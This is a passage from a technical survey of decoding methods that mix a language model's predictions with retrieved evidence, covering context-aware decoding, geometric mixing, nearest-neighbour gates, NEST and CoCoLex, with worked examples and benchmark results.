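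Another of their experiments shows a weakness of multiplying token by token. They combined GPT-2's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who also write. Multiplying the probabilities of complete sentences favoured "Carl Sagan", while multiplying at each token put relatively more weight on "a great guy", because "a" is a plausible next word after both prompts. Scores from a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-sentence scores and 0.09 with the token-by-token scores. A geometric mix might similarly favour vague wording when the model and the source give high probability to different names.

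One theoretical advantage of geometric mixing is that it commutes with Bayesian updating. If new evidence multiplies both distributions' probabilities by the same factors, updating before or after mixing gives the same result. *Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) identifies geometric mixing with the logarithmic opinion pool, an established way to combine forecasts and the only one with this property.

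### Context-aware decoding

The standard form of extrapolation is context-aware decoding, or CAD, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced. It runs one language model twice, with and without a document in the prompt, and computes

p(w) ∝ source(w) × (source(w) / model(w))^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need to be rescaled to sum to 1. The ratio in brackets is the factor by which the document changes a token's probability, and α sets how strongly to amplify that change. In logits, the formula is (1 + α) times the source's logits minus α times the model's logits. At α = 0, it reduces to ordinary decoding with the document in the prompt.

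Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model. The extrapolation row in the France table uses CAD with α = 0.5. At α = 1, Lyon's probability rises to 0.988.

In the original tests, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted name in place of the true answer. On news summaries, the same model's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of consistency with the article, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. In its subtitle, the paper presents CAD as a way to reduce hallucination, but both tests measure faithfulness to the supplied text, so a model scores a point on NQ-Swap by repeating the false name.

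Later tests found that CAD lowered accuracy on ordinary passages. In *ADACAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) ran CAD at α = 1 with Llama3-8B. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 77.9% on NQ-Swap but fell from 85.7% to 40.2% on TriviaQA. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) found a smaller loss in six models with up to 14 billion parameters. CAD gained 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the facts and lost 2.1 points on ordinary ones, where it gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary sampling answered correctly. At α = 2, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points.

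CAD can make a wrong token almost as likely as the correct answer, even when the model favors that answer both with and without the passage. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, and a correct passage raises it to 0.90. The passage also raises a stray token from 0.0001 to 0.01. At α = 1, "Paris" scores 0.90² / 0.80, or 1.01, and the stray token scores 0.01² / 0.0001, or 1.00. The scores are close because the passage multiplied the stray token's probability by a hundred, while the probability of "Paris" could rise by at most a quarter.

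Lee and colleagues trace part of the problem to what CAD subtracts. Asking the question without the passage also removes the instruction to use the passage, so the comparison changes two things at once. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, separates them by running the model on two altered prompts. One replaces the instruction with its opposite, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one. Writing L for a token's log-probability under the full prompt, the score is

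L + 1.0 × (L − L with the opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (L − L with an unrelated passage)

This gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but 3.7% of the answers that had been correct on ordinary passages became wrong. It runs the model three times per token, while CAD runs it twice.

### The power family

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, treat geometric mixing and extrapolation as a single "power family", with exponent 1 − τ on the model distribution and τ on the source distribution. CAD is the member with τ = 1 + α. They prove that geometric mixing and extrapolation are each the best solution to a different problem.

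For τ between 0 and 1, the problem is to find the mix closest to the model distribution that is still within a set distance of the source distribution. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mix to each distribution. In the France example, a limit of 1.04 allows the model distribution itself, a limit of 0.42 gives the even geometric mix, and a limit of zero forces the source distribution.

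For τ above 1, the aim is to stay close to the source while earning a reward for moving away from the model. The formula minimises

KL(mix‖source) − η × KL(mix‖model)

where η is the size of the reward and τ = 1 / (1 − η). CAD at α = 0.5 corresponds to η = 1/3, and CAD at α = 1 to η = 1/2. As η approaches 1, τ grows without limit.

When the mixing weight is between 0 and 1, the odds of one token against another always lie between the odds that the two distributions give. A token's mixed probability can still fall outside the range of its two original probabilities, although Jiang and colleagues describe the mixed values as "sandwiched" between the two. In the France table, the geometric mix gives "other" a probability of 0.173, higher than the original 0.15 and 0.10. When the weight is above 1, the odds have no limit.

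### Where the preference flips

The exponent at which the winner changes follows from the formula in two steps. Dividing the mixed probability of Paris by that of Lyon cancels Z, and taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers:

log-odds of the mix = (1 − τ) × A + τ × B

A is the log-odds of Paris against Lyon in the model distribution, log(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77. B is the same quantity in the source distribution, log(0.20 / 0.70) = −1.25. The result is a straight line in τ, which crosses zero at

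τ* = A / (A − B) = 2.77 / 4.03 ≈ 0.69

Below 0.69, greedy decoding writes "Paris", and above it "Lyon".

The linear mix switches from Paris to Lyon at a lower λ, 0.60. This threshold is calculated from differences in probability. The model assigns Paris 0.75 more than Lyon, and the source assigns Lyon 0.50 more than Paris, so λ* = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60.

The geometric rule is also more sensitive to very small probabilities. If the model gave Lyon 0.0001 instead of 0.05, with the rest going to "other", the linear flip would move only from 0.60 to 0.62, while the geometric flip would move from 0.69 to 0.88. The output of a gate designed for one formula therefore can't be used directly in the other.

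When the two distributions favor different tokens, the geometric flip, which is the value of τ at which the top token changes, always lies between 0 and 1. Raising τ past that point corrects the answer in a correction case, where the evidence is right and the model alone is wrong, but makes it wrong in a resistance case, where the model alone is right and the evidence is wrong. The same pair of distributions can occur in both cases, so no fixed τ suits both, as Jiang and colleagues' experiments confirmed. In an agreement case, where both sides are right, no τ from 0 to 1 changes the top token, but a τ above 1 can.

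Extrapolation may be needed even though τ = 1 already follows the source distribution, because that distribution comes from the same model and can still give a higher probability to the model's old error. This situation motivated CAD. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the model still answered that the country had won two.

Suppose the model assigns "Two" a probability of 0.90 and "Three" 0.05 without the document, and 0.50 and 0.40 with it. No linear or geometric mix of these distributions makes "Three" the most probable answer, but mild extrapolation does, once τ exceeds 1.08. If the document is false and the model has partly discounted it, the same extrapolation overrides a justified doubt.

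Extrapolation can also change where an answer ends, because the model stops by generating a token. If the document slightly favours continuing, a τ above 1 exaggerates the difference, and the answer runs on. If it favours stopping, the answer may end too early, as when Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

### The ideal weight

Neither optimisation result determines the right value of τ. *PAIR* (Park, Park and Xia, 2026) derives one from the size of the errors made by its two language models. A small model reads the documents, and a large one sees only the question and the answer so far. The system adds their logits with fixed weights, so this is geometric mixing with the small model as the source. A model's error is the distance between its logits and those the large model would produce if it read the documents too.

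Suppose each side's errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with the other side's. The expected squared error of the mix is then

τ² × E(source) + (1 − τ)² × E(model)

where E is a side's expected squared error. Setting the slope to zero gives τ × E(source) = (1 − τ) × E(model), and therefore

τ* = E(model) / (E(source) + E(model))

Each distribution's weight is proportional to the other's squared error. If the model's squared error is four times the source's, the source has a weight of 0.8 and the model has a weight of 0.2.

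Park and colleagues estimated the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full-context large model. This divergence is roughly proportional to a weighted squared error when the distributions are close. The formula gave a weight of 0.70 for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents, and 0.83 for LoCoMo, a test on long conversations. The best of the four weights they tried were 0.70 and 0.85, respectively. This is limited support for the formula because they tried only values from 0.70 to 0.85, and both of the best weights were at the ends of that range. A separate comparison on four datasets is more convincing because the weight that brought the mix closest to the full-context model was within 0.05 of the estimate every time.

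These weights are fixed for a whole dataset, while a gate needs one for each token. On HotpotQA, the small model's average divergence from the full-context model was 0.289, and a fixed mix without extra training reduced it to 0.243. Choosing the closer of the two mixed models at each token would have reduced it to 0.186, so which model is closer changes from token to token. These figures measure closeness to the full-context model rather than truth, so if that model repeats a false passage, a small model that repeats it too has no measured error.

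The formula also fails when the two sides make the same mistakes. If C is the covariance of their errors, which is positive when they tend to err in the same direction, the best exponent becomes

τ* = (E(model) − C) / (E(source) + E(model) − 2C)

With squared errors of 4 for the model and 1 for the source, τ* is 0.8 when C = 0, 1 when C = 1, and 1.25 when C = 1.5. A value above 1 means extrapolating by subtracting the model, which cancels part of the error that both sides share. This may be why CAD can help when both distributions come from one network, although using a fixed α means assuming the same amount of shared error at every token.

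Corpus counts share fewer of the model's errors. Liu and colleagues found that infini-gram predicted more than 20% of the tokens to which Llama-2 models gave very low probability. Among those whose context had only one continuation in the corpus, it predicted up to half.

The larger difficulty is that errors can't be measured during decoding, so most gates use confidence instead. When infini-gram finds only one continuation, it assigns it a probability of 1, but that continuation is still wrong a quarter of the time. In the France example, the entropies are 0.61 for the model and 0.80 for the source. Using them in place of the squared errors gives τ = 0.43, and greedy decoding correctly writes "Paris". If France had moved its capital to Lyon after the model was trained, the same two distributions would give the same weight and the same answer, which would then be wrong.

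## Setting the weight by how reliable the retrieved evidence looks

A decoder can't measure the errors that determine the ideal source weight, so a gate can instead use properties of the search results, such as how closely the retrieved text matches the text so far and how strongly it favours one next token. These signals take little extra computation because the search produces most of them anyway. None of them measures whether the retrieved text is true, and a false sentence can match the current text as closely as a true one.

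### Signals from the search

| Signal | High when | Doesn't reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the nearest neighbour | A stored context resembles the current text | Whether the neighbours agree on the next token |
| Concentration on one token | The neighbours continue in the same way | How similar the neighbours are |
| Length of a matching phrase | The corpus contains a long stretch of the current text | Whether the phrase has the same subject |
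| Count of a matching phrase | The phrase is common | Whether its occurrences are independent |
| Retriever score | A passage suits the prompt | Which token comes next |

The source distribution can be concentrated on one token even when the retrieved contexts have low similarity to the current text. In the earlier France example, three neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 gave "Paris" a probability of 0.69. Adding 10 to each distance shrinks all three weights by the same factor, so "Paris" still gets 0.69, although the stored contexts now barely resemble the text. A gate that uses only the source distribution would therefore set the same mixing weight in both cases.

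The length of a phrase match seems more useful than its count, which made little difference to infini-gram's accuracy. That casts some doubt on count-based weights such as the one in *Nacrith*. Liu and colleagues found that when a match was at least 13 tokens long and had only one continuation, that continuation was correct more than 80% of the time. But half of all matches were six tokens or shorter. Text that Llama-2 70B wrote with greedy decoding also had longer matches than human text, so a gate tuned on human text may rely on the corpus too often during generation.

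Abu-Shaira and Shi combine match length with frequency and recency in their prefix tree, but they divide each frequency score by the highest among competing continuations. A continuation without competitors therefore gets the full frequency score whether it has occurred once or a thousand times.

A retriever score applies to a whole passage, so it is the same for a date as for the word "in" before it. Li and colleagues use retriever scores only to rank passages. They run a keyword search and a search by meaning, and give more weight to the search whose top result scores further above its hundredth.

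### Weights based on similarity

In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) made λ depend on the distance to the nearest neighbour. They divided the tokens of a validation text into 32 equal-sized groups by that distance and chose the λ that gave each group the lowest perplexity. At test time, the system uses the λ of the group that the nearest neighbour's distance falls into.

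The table gives perplexities for two kinds of text. For the rows marked "overlaps removed", the researchers deleted every stored context that shared a phrase of eight or more words with the test text, along with the words around it.

| Test text | Stored contexts | Model alone | Fixed λ | λ set by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | All | 18.65 | 16.12 | 15.50 |
| WikiText-103 | Overlaps removed | 18.65 | 18.05 | 18.03 |
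| Books (PG-19) | All | 50.95 | 43.93 | 43.58 |
| Books (PG-19) | Overlaps removed | 50.95 | 44.97 | 44.78 |

On WikiText-103, the similarity gate improved on a fixed λ by 3.8%. That dataset contains a lot of duplicated text, and removing the overlaps eliminated about three quarters of the benefit of mixing and almost all of the gate's additional benefit. The gate was therefore probably doing little more than detecting near-copies. Replacing the distance between hidden states with a simple measure of shared words supports this reading, since perplexity rose only from 15.50 to 15.54. The books repeat each other less. The gate's advantage on them was much smaller, but about half of it remained after the overlaps were removed.

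Detecting near-copies can still be useful for factual text if the store contains a reliable sentence in nearly the same words. But Drozdov and colleagues measured only perplexity and generated no text. Mixing lowered perplexity on every part of speech, including by 16% on adjectives, so we can learn little about names and dates from the overall gain.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, replaced the groups with a formula:

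λ = max(0, 1 − d / D)

Here d is the distance to the nearest neighbour and D is a cut-off, set to 100 after tests of values from 5 to 200. At a distance of 20, λ is 0.8, and at 100 or more the system ignores the neighbours. For each sentence, the system first retrieves a few similar translated sentences and searches only those, much as NEST later did with passages.

The formula was tested on German-to-English translation in four subject areas, using BLEU, a score based on phrases shared with a reference translation. With two retrieved sentences, the translation model alone averaged 35.9, mixing without the formula averaged 39.6, and mixing with it averaged 45.4. On the Koran, however, the formula lowered the score from 18.4 to 17.6. The average gain is large and the formula needs no training, but BLEU doesn't distinguish a false statement from an unusual translation.

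### Trained gates

Another approach is to learn the weight from data. *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models* (2016) used a small neural network to weight phrases of different lengths. The network's inputs included whether each phrase had occurred in the training corpus and how often.

Junxian He and colleagues trained a gate for kNN-LM in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, mainly to avoid unnecessary searches. They found that the neighbours gave the actual next token at least as much probability as the model did for only 39% of tokens. Mixing therefore made the prediction worse for the other 61%, even though it improved perplexity overall. The gate is a small network that predicts λ, and the system skips the search when λ is low. Skipping half the searches raised the speed from 277 to 530 tokens per second and increased perplexity only from 16.65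 to 16.67.

The network makes its prediction before the search, so its inputs are the model's hidden state, top probability and entropy, plus corpus statistics about the last few words. As Drozdov and colleagues point out, it can't respond when the search finds nothing relevant. The network also has to be trained on separate text, because the store already contains the language model's training text. Junxian He and colleagues used 90% of their validation data for this, which *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (2022) criticises.

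*kNN-Adapter* (2023) adds the retrieved neighbours to the gate's inputs. One version predicts a separate weight for every token in the vocabulary, so the neighbours can count more for one candidate token and the model more for another.

### How NEST generates text

NEST, Li and colleagues' system that searches a small store built from 40 retrieved passages, needs no trained gate. At each token, it finds 1,024 neighbours and compares the nearest with the furthest:

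r = (smallest squared distance) / (largest squared distance)

λ = σ((a − r) / b)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The offset a sets the ratio at which λ is 0.5, and the scale b sets how sharply λ changes around that point. Li and colleagues call this the relative retrieval confidence. They put the weight on the language model, so the formula here is theirs with the sign reversed. With their settings for Wikipedia, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, λ falls from 0.95 at r = 0 to 0.001 at r = 1. (The paper's pseudocode omits the absolute values from the ratio. Taken literally, that would turn the ratio upside down and keep λ below 0.001 at every token.)

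In an invented example, the text so far is "The bridge opened in", and a retrieved passage contains "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of litigation". The nearest neighbour has a squared distance of 20 and the furthest has 100, so r = 0.2 and λ = 0.73. The model favours a different year:

| Next token | Model distribution | Source distribution | Mix at λ = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
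| 1932 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| other | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Greedy decoding picks "1932". Because λ is above 0.5, NEST also drafts the words that follow "1932" in the passage, up to 64 tokens in total. If several neighbours end in "1932", it copies from the one with the highest probability. If λ were below 0.5, NEST would output only "1932" at this step.

The system then checks the draft from left to right. For each copied token it computes

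score = min(1, mix(token) / (γ × highest probability in the mix))

and keeps the token if the score is above 0.5. The parameter γ controls how strict the test is. At γ = 0.05, the setting for the 70B model, a copied token passes if its mixed probability is more than one fortieth of the top token's. Suppose the mix gives these values:

| Copied token | Its probability | Top token and its probability | Score | Result |
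|---|---|---|---|---|
| after | 0.30 | "and", 0.40 | 1 | Keep |
| eight | 0.02 | "six", 0.40 | 1 | Keep |
| years | 0.90 | "years", 0.90 | 1 | Keep |
| of | 0.80 | "of", 0.80 | 1 | Keep |
| litigation | 0.004 | "construction", 0.50 | 0.16 | Reject |

NEST replaces the rejected token with the top token, discards everything after it, and continues from there. If the whole draft passes, it drafts the next stretch of the same passage. It also masks copied text so that it can't copy the same words again.

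The example shows two ways errors can get through. First, the test keeps "eight" even though the mix makes "six" twenty times as likely, so a copied number can remain even when the mix strongly favors another. Second, the passage doesn't support the finished sentence, "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction". Most of its words have an exact source, but replacing the last one changed the claim.

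Copying also makes generation faster, because the model can check several tokens at once. Li and colleagues report a 1.8-fold speed-up for the 70B model, measured against an implementation not optimised for speed. In the biography test, 58.6% of that model's tokens were copied from the corpus, in stretches averaging seven tokens. For the 7B model, which used a much more lenient γ of 0.0005, the share was 95.5% and the average stretch was 28 tokens.

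### The drawback of a relative score

NEST's λ depends only on the ratio of two distances. The next table compares it with Dai and colleagues' formula at a cut-off of 100, using the same invented distances.

| Neighbours | Nearest | Furthest | λ from NEST | λ from Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One close, others further away | 20 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All close | 4 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.96 |
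| All far away | 400 | 500 | 0.007 | 0 |
| All far away but spread out | 200 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0 |

NEST gives neighbours little weight when they are all equally distant, whether they are close or far. If many passages contained almost the same sentence, they would get almost no weight, although they would be the best match available. This should be uncommon with 1,024 neighbours from 40 Wikipedia passages, since some neighbours will usually be far away. The problem in the last row is probably more common. Even when no passage is relevant, one neighbour may be much closer than the rest, which makes λ high.

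The ratio r also depends on how many neighbours the system retrieves. Retrieving more can only increase the largest distance, which lowers r and raises λ even when the evidence is no better. With a single neighbour, r is always 1 and λ is 0.001.

The advantage of a ratio is that it has no units. Distances between hidden states can differ greatly between models, so an absolute cut-off may need new tuning for each. Li and colleagues used the same offset and scale for Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For legal text, they changed only the offset, to 0.2.

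### NEST's results

The main test of factuality used FActScore to score biographies written by the models. FActScore splits a text into short claims and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports, with a penalty for short answers. Li and colleagues automated both the splitting and the checking, using their own model to split the text.

| Method | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
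| Model alone | 27.2 | 28.8 | 34.2 |
| Neighbours mixed in at a fixed λ of 0.3 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 36.1 |
| NEST | 38.9 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Passages in the prompt | 56.5 | 59.1 | 52.9 |
| Passages in the prompt and NEST | 55.1 | 58.4 | 59.2 |

For the 70B model, NEST raised the score by 7.4 points, the paper's headline 21.6% relative improvement. Putting the passages in the prompt raised it by 18.7 points. Even with NEST, the model scored less than half of the maximum, though the length penalty may account for part of the shortfall.

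Adding NEST to a prompt that already contained the passages raised the 70B model's score by 6.3 points but slightly lowered the scores of the two smaller models. Some of the 70B model's gain reflects longer answers. It made 42 claims per biography on average with the passages alone and 54 with NEST added, and Li and colleagues say that the length penalty lowered the prompt method's score.

A separate comparison on validation data helps isolate the gate's effect by adding NEST's parts to the 7B model one at a time. Mixing at a fixed λ scored 34.8 on biographies. Setting λ by relative retrieval confidence raised this to 41.6, copying longer stretches left it unchanged, and the acceptance test raised it to 46.8. This is fairly direct evidence that a source-side gate can improve on a fixed weight. But Li and colleagues also tuned the system on biographies, and Wikipedia was both the text NEST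 copied from and the reference for FActScore, so the scores measure agreement with Wikipedia more directly than truth.

Gains on short questions were small. The share of the 70B model's responses that contained a correct answer rose from 50.1% to 51.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 39.5% to 41.4% on HotpotQA. With passages in the prompt, the shares were 55.4% and 52.5%.

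NEST's clearest advantage over the prompt method was on TruthfulQA, where the 70B model scored 0.70 with NEST and 0.40 with passages in the prompt. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the stronger influence of misleading passages in the prompt. However, the model alone also scored 0.70, so NEST avoided the drop without making the answers more truthful. The gate may have helped, since mixing at a fixed λ lowered the 70B model's score to 0.58, but on the 7B model the fixed λ did better, scoring 0.66 to NEST's 0.45.

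Later work seems to treat NEST mainly as a way to speed up decoding. *Oilbird* (2026), for example, cites it in research on drafting tokens for a model to verify. Nobody appears to have repeated the biography test with a newer model or an independent scorer, so the evidence for NEST's factuality still comes from one set of experiments with Llama-2.

### A theory of nearest-neighbour gating

Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, ask what the best gate would be if the true probabilities were known. In their setting, which is simpler than text generation, a query x is a point in space with one answer from a fixed list. A frozen model assigns each answer a probability, and a memory holds n earlier queries with their answers. The source distribution is the share of x's k nearest neighbours in memory that have each answer, and the system mixes it linearly with the model's distribution.

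They measure how well the memory covers a query with a trust weight:

w(x) = average of exp(−distance²) over the k neighbours

The trust weight is near 1 when the neighbours are close and near 0 when they are far. Unlike NEST's ratio, it distinguishes neighbours that are all close from neighbours that are all far. But it depends on the scale of the distances. A squared distance of 20, as in the bridge example, gives a weight of about two billionths, so anyone applying it to a language model's hidden states would first have to rescale them.

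The gate should minimise the average of

−log mix(correct answer) + ζ × λ(x) × (1 − w(x))

The first term penalises low probability on the correct answer, and the second penalises relying on distant neighbours. The constant ζ sets the strength of the second penalty.

If λ must be 0 or 1, the best gate follows from comparing two costs. Write loss(source) and loss(model) for the expected value of −log p(answer) under each distribution, where the answer follows its true probabilities. The gate uses the source when

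loss(source) + ζ × (1 − w(x)) < loss(model)

and otherwise uses the model. Suppose the source's loss is 0.7, the model's is 1.2, and ζ = 1. With a trust weight of 0.8, the source costs 0.9, so the gate chooses it. With a trust weight of 0.4, the source costs 1.3, and the gate keeps the model even though the neighbours would predict better.

A real decoder can't apply this rule because both losses depend on the true probabilities. The all-or-nothing form is also a poor fit for next-token prediction, because the source's loss is infinite if any possible next token is missing from the neighbours, and 1,024 neighbours can cover only a small part of a vocabulary. Biau and Boyer note that λ could take any value from 0 to 1. An intermediate λ keeps some of the model's probability for every token, and a simple numerical search finds the best value, but their main results concern the all-or-nothing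 gate.

They define hallucination as discordance, the trust weight times the probability that the model gives to answers other than the neighbours' favourite. This is closer to an unfaithful statement than to a factual error. Their main theorem describes how the gate changes discordance as the memory grows, under these assumptions:

- The memory and the new queries come from the same distribution, with correctly matched answers.
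- The query lies in a region that the memory covers.
- One answer is the most likely, and the true probabilities change smoothly between nearby queries.
- The number of neighbours k grows without limit, but ever more slowly than the memory.

The neighbours' shares then approach the true probabilities and the trust weight approaches 1. In the limit, the gate chooses the source wherever the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and discordance falls by

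(true probability of the best answer) − (model's probability of that answer)

This amount can be negative. If the true probability is 0.70 and the model gives 0.40, discordance falls by 0.30. If the model gives 0.95, discordance rises by 0.25, because the gate replaces an overconfident distribution with an accurate one. In the second case, greedy decoding would give the correct answer with or without the gate.

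The theorem shows that a large enough memory makes random variation among the neighbours unimportant. But its assumptions make the memory an almost perfect guide to the truth, so a gate's preference for it is unsurprising. The theorem doesn't show that mixing reduces false statements when documents are incomplete or wrong.

Biau and Boyer tested the framework on artificial data and on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, without a language model. For the digits, they randomised 30% of the labels used to train a simple classifier, but gave the memory the correct labels. The classifier alone was right on 93.3% of test images, the neighbours alone on 94.4%, and the gated system on 95.4%. After they added heavy noise to the images, the figures fell to about 32%, 39% and 44%. The average trust weight also fell as the noise increased, so the system used the memory less often.

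Distance can reveal this noise because the noise moved the queries away from the memory. But as Biau and Boyer acknowledge, the trust weight doesn't detect wrong answers in the memory, because it depends only on where the stored queries are. If the stored answer for every neighbour of a query about France's capital were "Lyon", the trust weight would be the same as if it were "Paris".

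## Setting the weight by how sure the language model is

A gate can use the language model's own confidence instead of judging the search results. It follows the model when confidence in the next token is high and consults the source when confidence is low. Measuring confidence by entropy takes almost no extra compute, since decoding already produces the full distribution, and the method works with any source. It assumes that the model is usually right when it is confident and that the source is more reliable than the model when it isn't.

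### Learned forerunners

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a network for summarising news that could either generate a word or copy one from the article. They called it a pointer-generator. At each step the network computes attention weights, which show how strongly it is drawing on each word of the article. These weights double as the source distribution, so a word's copying probability is the total attention on all its occurrences. The mix is linear, and a small learned formula sets the source weight:

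λ = 1 − σ(a · context + b · state + c · previous word + d)

Here "context" is an attention-weighted summary of the article, "state" is the network's internal state, and the network learns a, b, c and d during training. The formula adds 1,153 parameters to a network that has about 21.5 million.

Copying let the network write names outside its 50,000-word vocabulary. In one summary, the version without copying replaced Muhammadu Buhari's name with two unknown-word symbols and said he planned to destabilise Nigeria's economy. The pointer-generator correctly gave his name and his promise to fight corruption. Copying raised ROUGE-L from 28.8 to 33.4, and adding a mechanism to reduce repetition raised it to 36.4. Using the article's first three sentences as the summary scored 36.6.

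Training rewarded the network only for predicting the next word of a reference summary, so nothing forced λ to track reliability. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, found that pointer networks copy most of the time and still make factual errors. They blame the errors on attention moving wrongly between parts of the article, which can join true fragments into a false sentence. Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suspects that the network learns to copy early in training and never properly learns to generate.

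Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, tried to separate words that need evidence from words that don't. Their systems wrote the first sentence of a biography from a table of facts, and gave each word a confidence score:

C(w) = A + (1 − A) × B(w)

A measures how much the table influenced the word. B(w) is the word's probability under a separate language model that learns only the stock phrasing of biographies. If A is 0.3, "born", with B(w) = 0.9, scores 0.93, while "attorney", with B(w) = 0.01, scores 0.31. If the table had strongly influenced "attorney", raising A to 0.8, the word would score 0.80. A low score marks a content word that the network generated without drawing on the table. In one case, the table for a mobster mentioned an FBI surveillance photo. An ordinary pointer-generator called him a "criminal defense attorney", while the new system stopped at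 "is an American".

The method trains the network mainly on the high-scoring words of each reference sentence, then favours high-scoring words during decoding. Human raters judged 500 sentences from each system. Adding the method to a pointer-generator raised the share of faithful sentences from 79.6% to 86.8%. It also shortened the average sentence from 19.1 to 17.0 words, so some of the gain came from leaving information out.

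Tian and colleagues also tried replacing their score with the network's own probability for the word. Precision, measured automatically, fell from 79.5 to 78.8, which was still above the plain pointer-generator's 77.6. The network's probability therefore gave about three fifths of the gain, although it doesn't distinguish facts from stock phrases.

### CoCoLex

Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, applied the rule to legal text without any training. Their system works as follows:

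1. Put the retrieved passages in the model's prompt.
2. For every token in the passages, store the model's last-layer hidden state and the token that comes next.
3. At each token of the answer, compute a copy distribution from the nearest stored states, as kNN-LM does.
4. Mix this linearly with the model's own distribution, using a weight based on entropy.

The model distribution in this mix differs from the one defined so far because the model has already read the passages. The distribution's entropy therefore measures how sure the model is after seeing the evidence.

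As the paper's main text gives it, the source weight is

λ = 1 − exp(−H / log V)

where H is the entropy and V the vocabulary size. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one of the two models tested, has 32,768 tokens, so log V is 10.4. The table gives entropy in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce.

| Entropy | λ from the printed formula | λ with the appendix's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
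| 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10.4 (the maximum) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The gate as printed gives copying little weight. At an entropy of 3 nats, roughly that of an even choice among twenty tokens, copying gets a weight of 0.25 and the model gets 0.75. A token with a copy probability of 1 then overtakes the model's top token only if the model's own probabilities for the two differ by less than 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. At 1 nat, the difference must be less than 0.10.

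According to the appendix, Santosh and colleagues kept the model's weight between 0.2 and 0.8, so the source always got at least 0.2, even when the model was certain. The source gets exactly this minimum whenever the entropy of the model's prediction is below 2.3 nats, about the entropy of an even choice among ten tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text fall well below that, so in the experiments CoCoLex mostly gave the source a fixed weight of 0.2 and raised it only when the model was unusually uncertain.

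The system also smooths the weight by averaging each value with the preceding ones. Suppose the printed formula gives the language model a weight of 1 at one token and 0.75 at the next, where a name begins. Averaging the two gives 0.875, which cuts the knowledge source's weight from 0.25 to 0.125. Smoothing prevents erratic jumps, but it also weakens the gate's response to a sudden rise in entropy and delays part of it until the next token, when the model may already have chosen the wrong name.

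### Results on legal text

The five datasets cover contracts (CUAD), Australian law (OALQA), financial regulations from Abu Dhabi (ObliQA), judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (AQuAECHR) and US federal cases (CLERC). The scores come from AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well one text supports another. Each cell gives the answer's agreement with the reference answer, then with the supplied passages. AdaCAD is a version of CAD that varies its strength with how much the two distributions differ.

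| Mistral-7B | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD | Copying at a fixed λ of 0.5 | CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | 68.2 / 76.3 | 69.6 / 79.6 | 69.6 / 79.6 | 70.7 / 80.7 | 71.1 / 81.0 |
| OALQA | 41.4 / 59.9 | 42.9 / 59.0 | 42.5 / 59.4 | 48.6 / 60.1 | 49.8 / 60.9 |
| ObliQA | 73.4 / 90.8 | 71.1 / 89.7 | 71.0 / 89.6 | 85.4 / 93.5 | 86.0 / 96.0 |
| AQuAECHR | 52.8 / 89.7 | 49.2 / 89.3 | 48.7 / 89.4 | 59.8 / 91.9 | 60.1 / 92.3 |
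| CLERC | 42.4 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 66.4 | 35.1 / 66.5 | 54.9 / 78.6 | 58.1 / 79.5 |

CoCoLex scored highest on both measures for every dataset, including with the other model, Saul-7B, a version of Mistral trained further on legal text. CAD and AdaCAD gave a clear improvement only on contracts, where answers average 31 words, compared with 90 to 194 in the other datasets.

Most of the gain, though, came from copying rather than from the gate. Averaged over the five datasets, copying at a fixed weight raised Mistral's agreement with the reference by 8.2 points, and the gate added another 1.2. For Saul, the gains were 14.4 and 2.0 points. The fixed version used a λ of 0.5, while CoCoLex's λ was usually near 0.2. Santosh and colleagues didn't test a fixed weight of 0.2, so the gate's gain may come mostly from a better average weight rather than from confidence.

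The baseline may also have been unusually weak. All the methods used a repetition penalty of 1.5, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty covered the prompt, as it does by default in common software, it made ordinary decoding less likely to quote the passages, and the copy distribution would have partly offset this effect.

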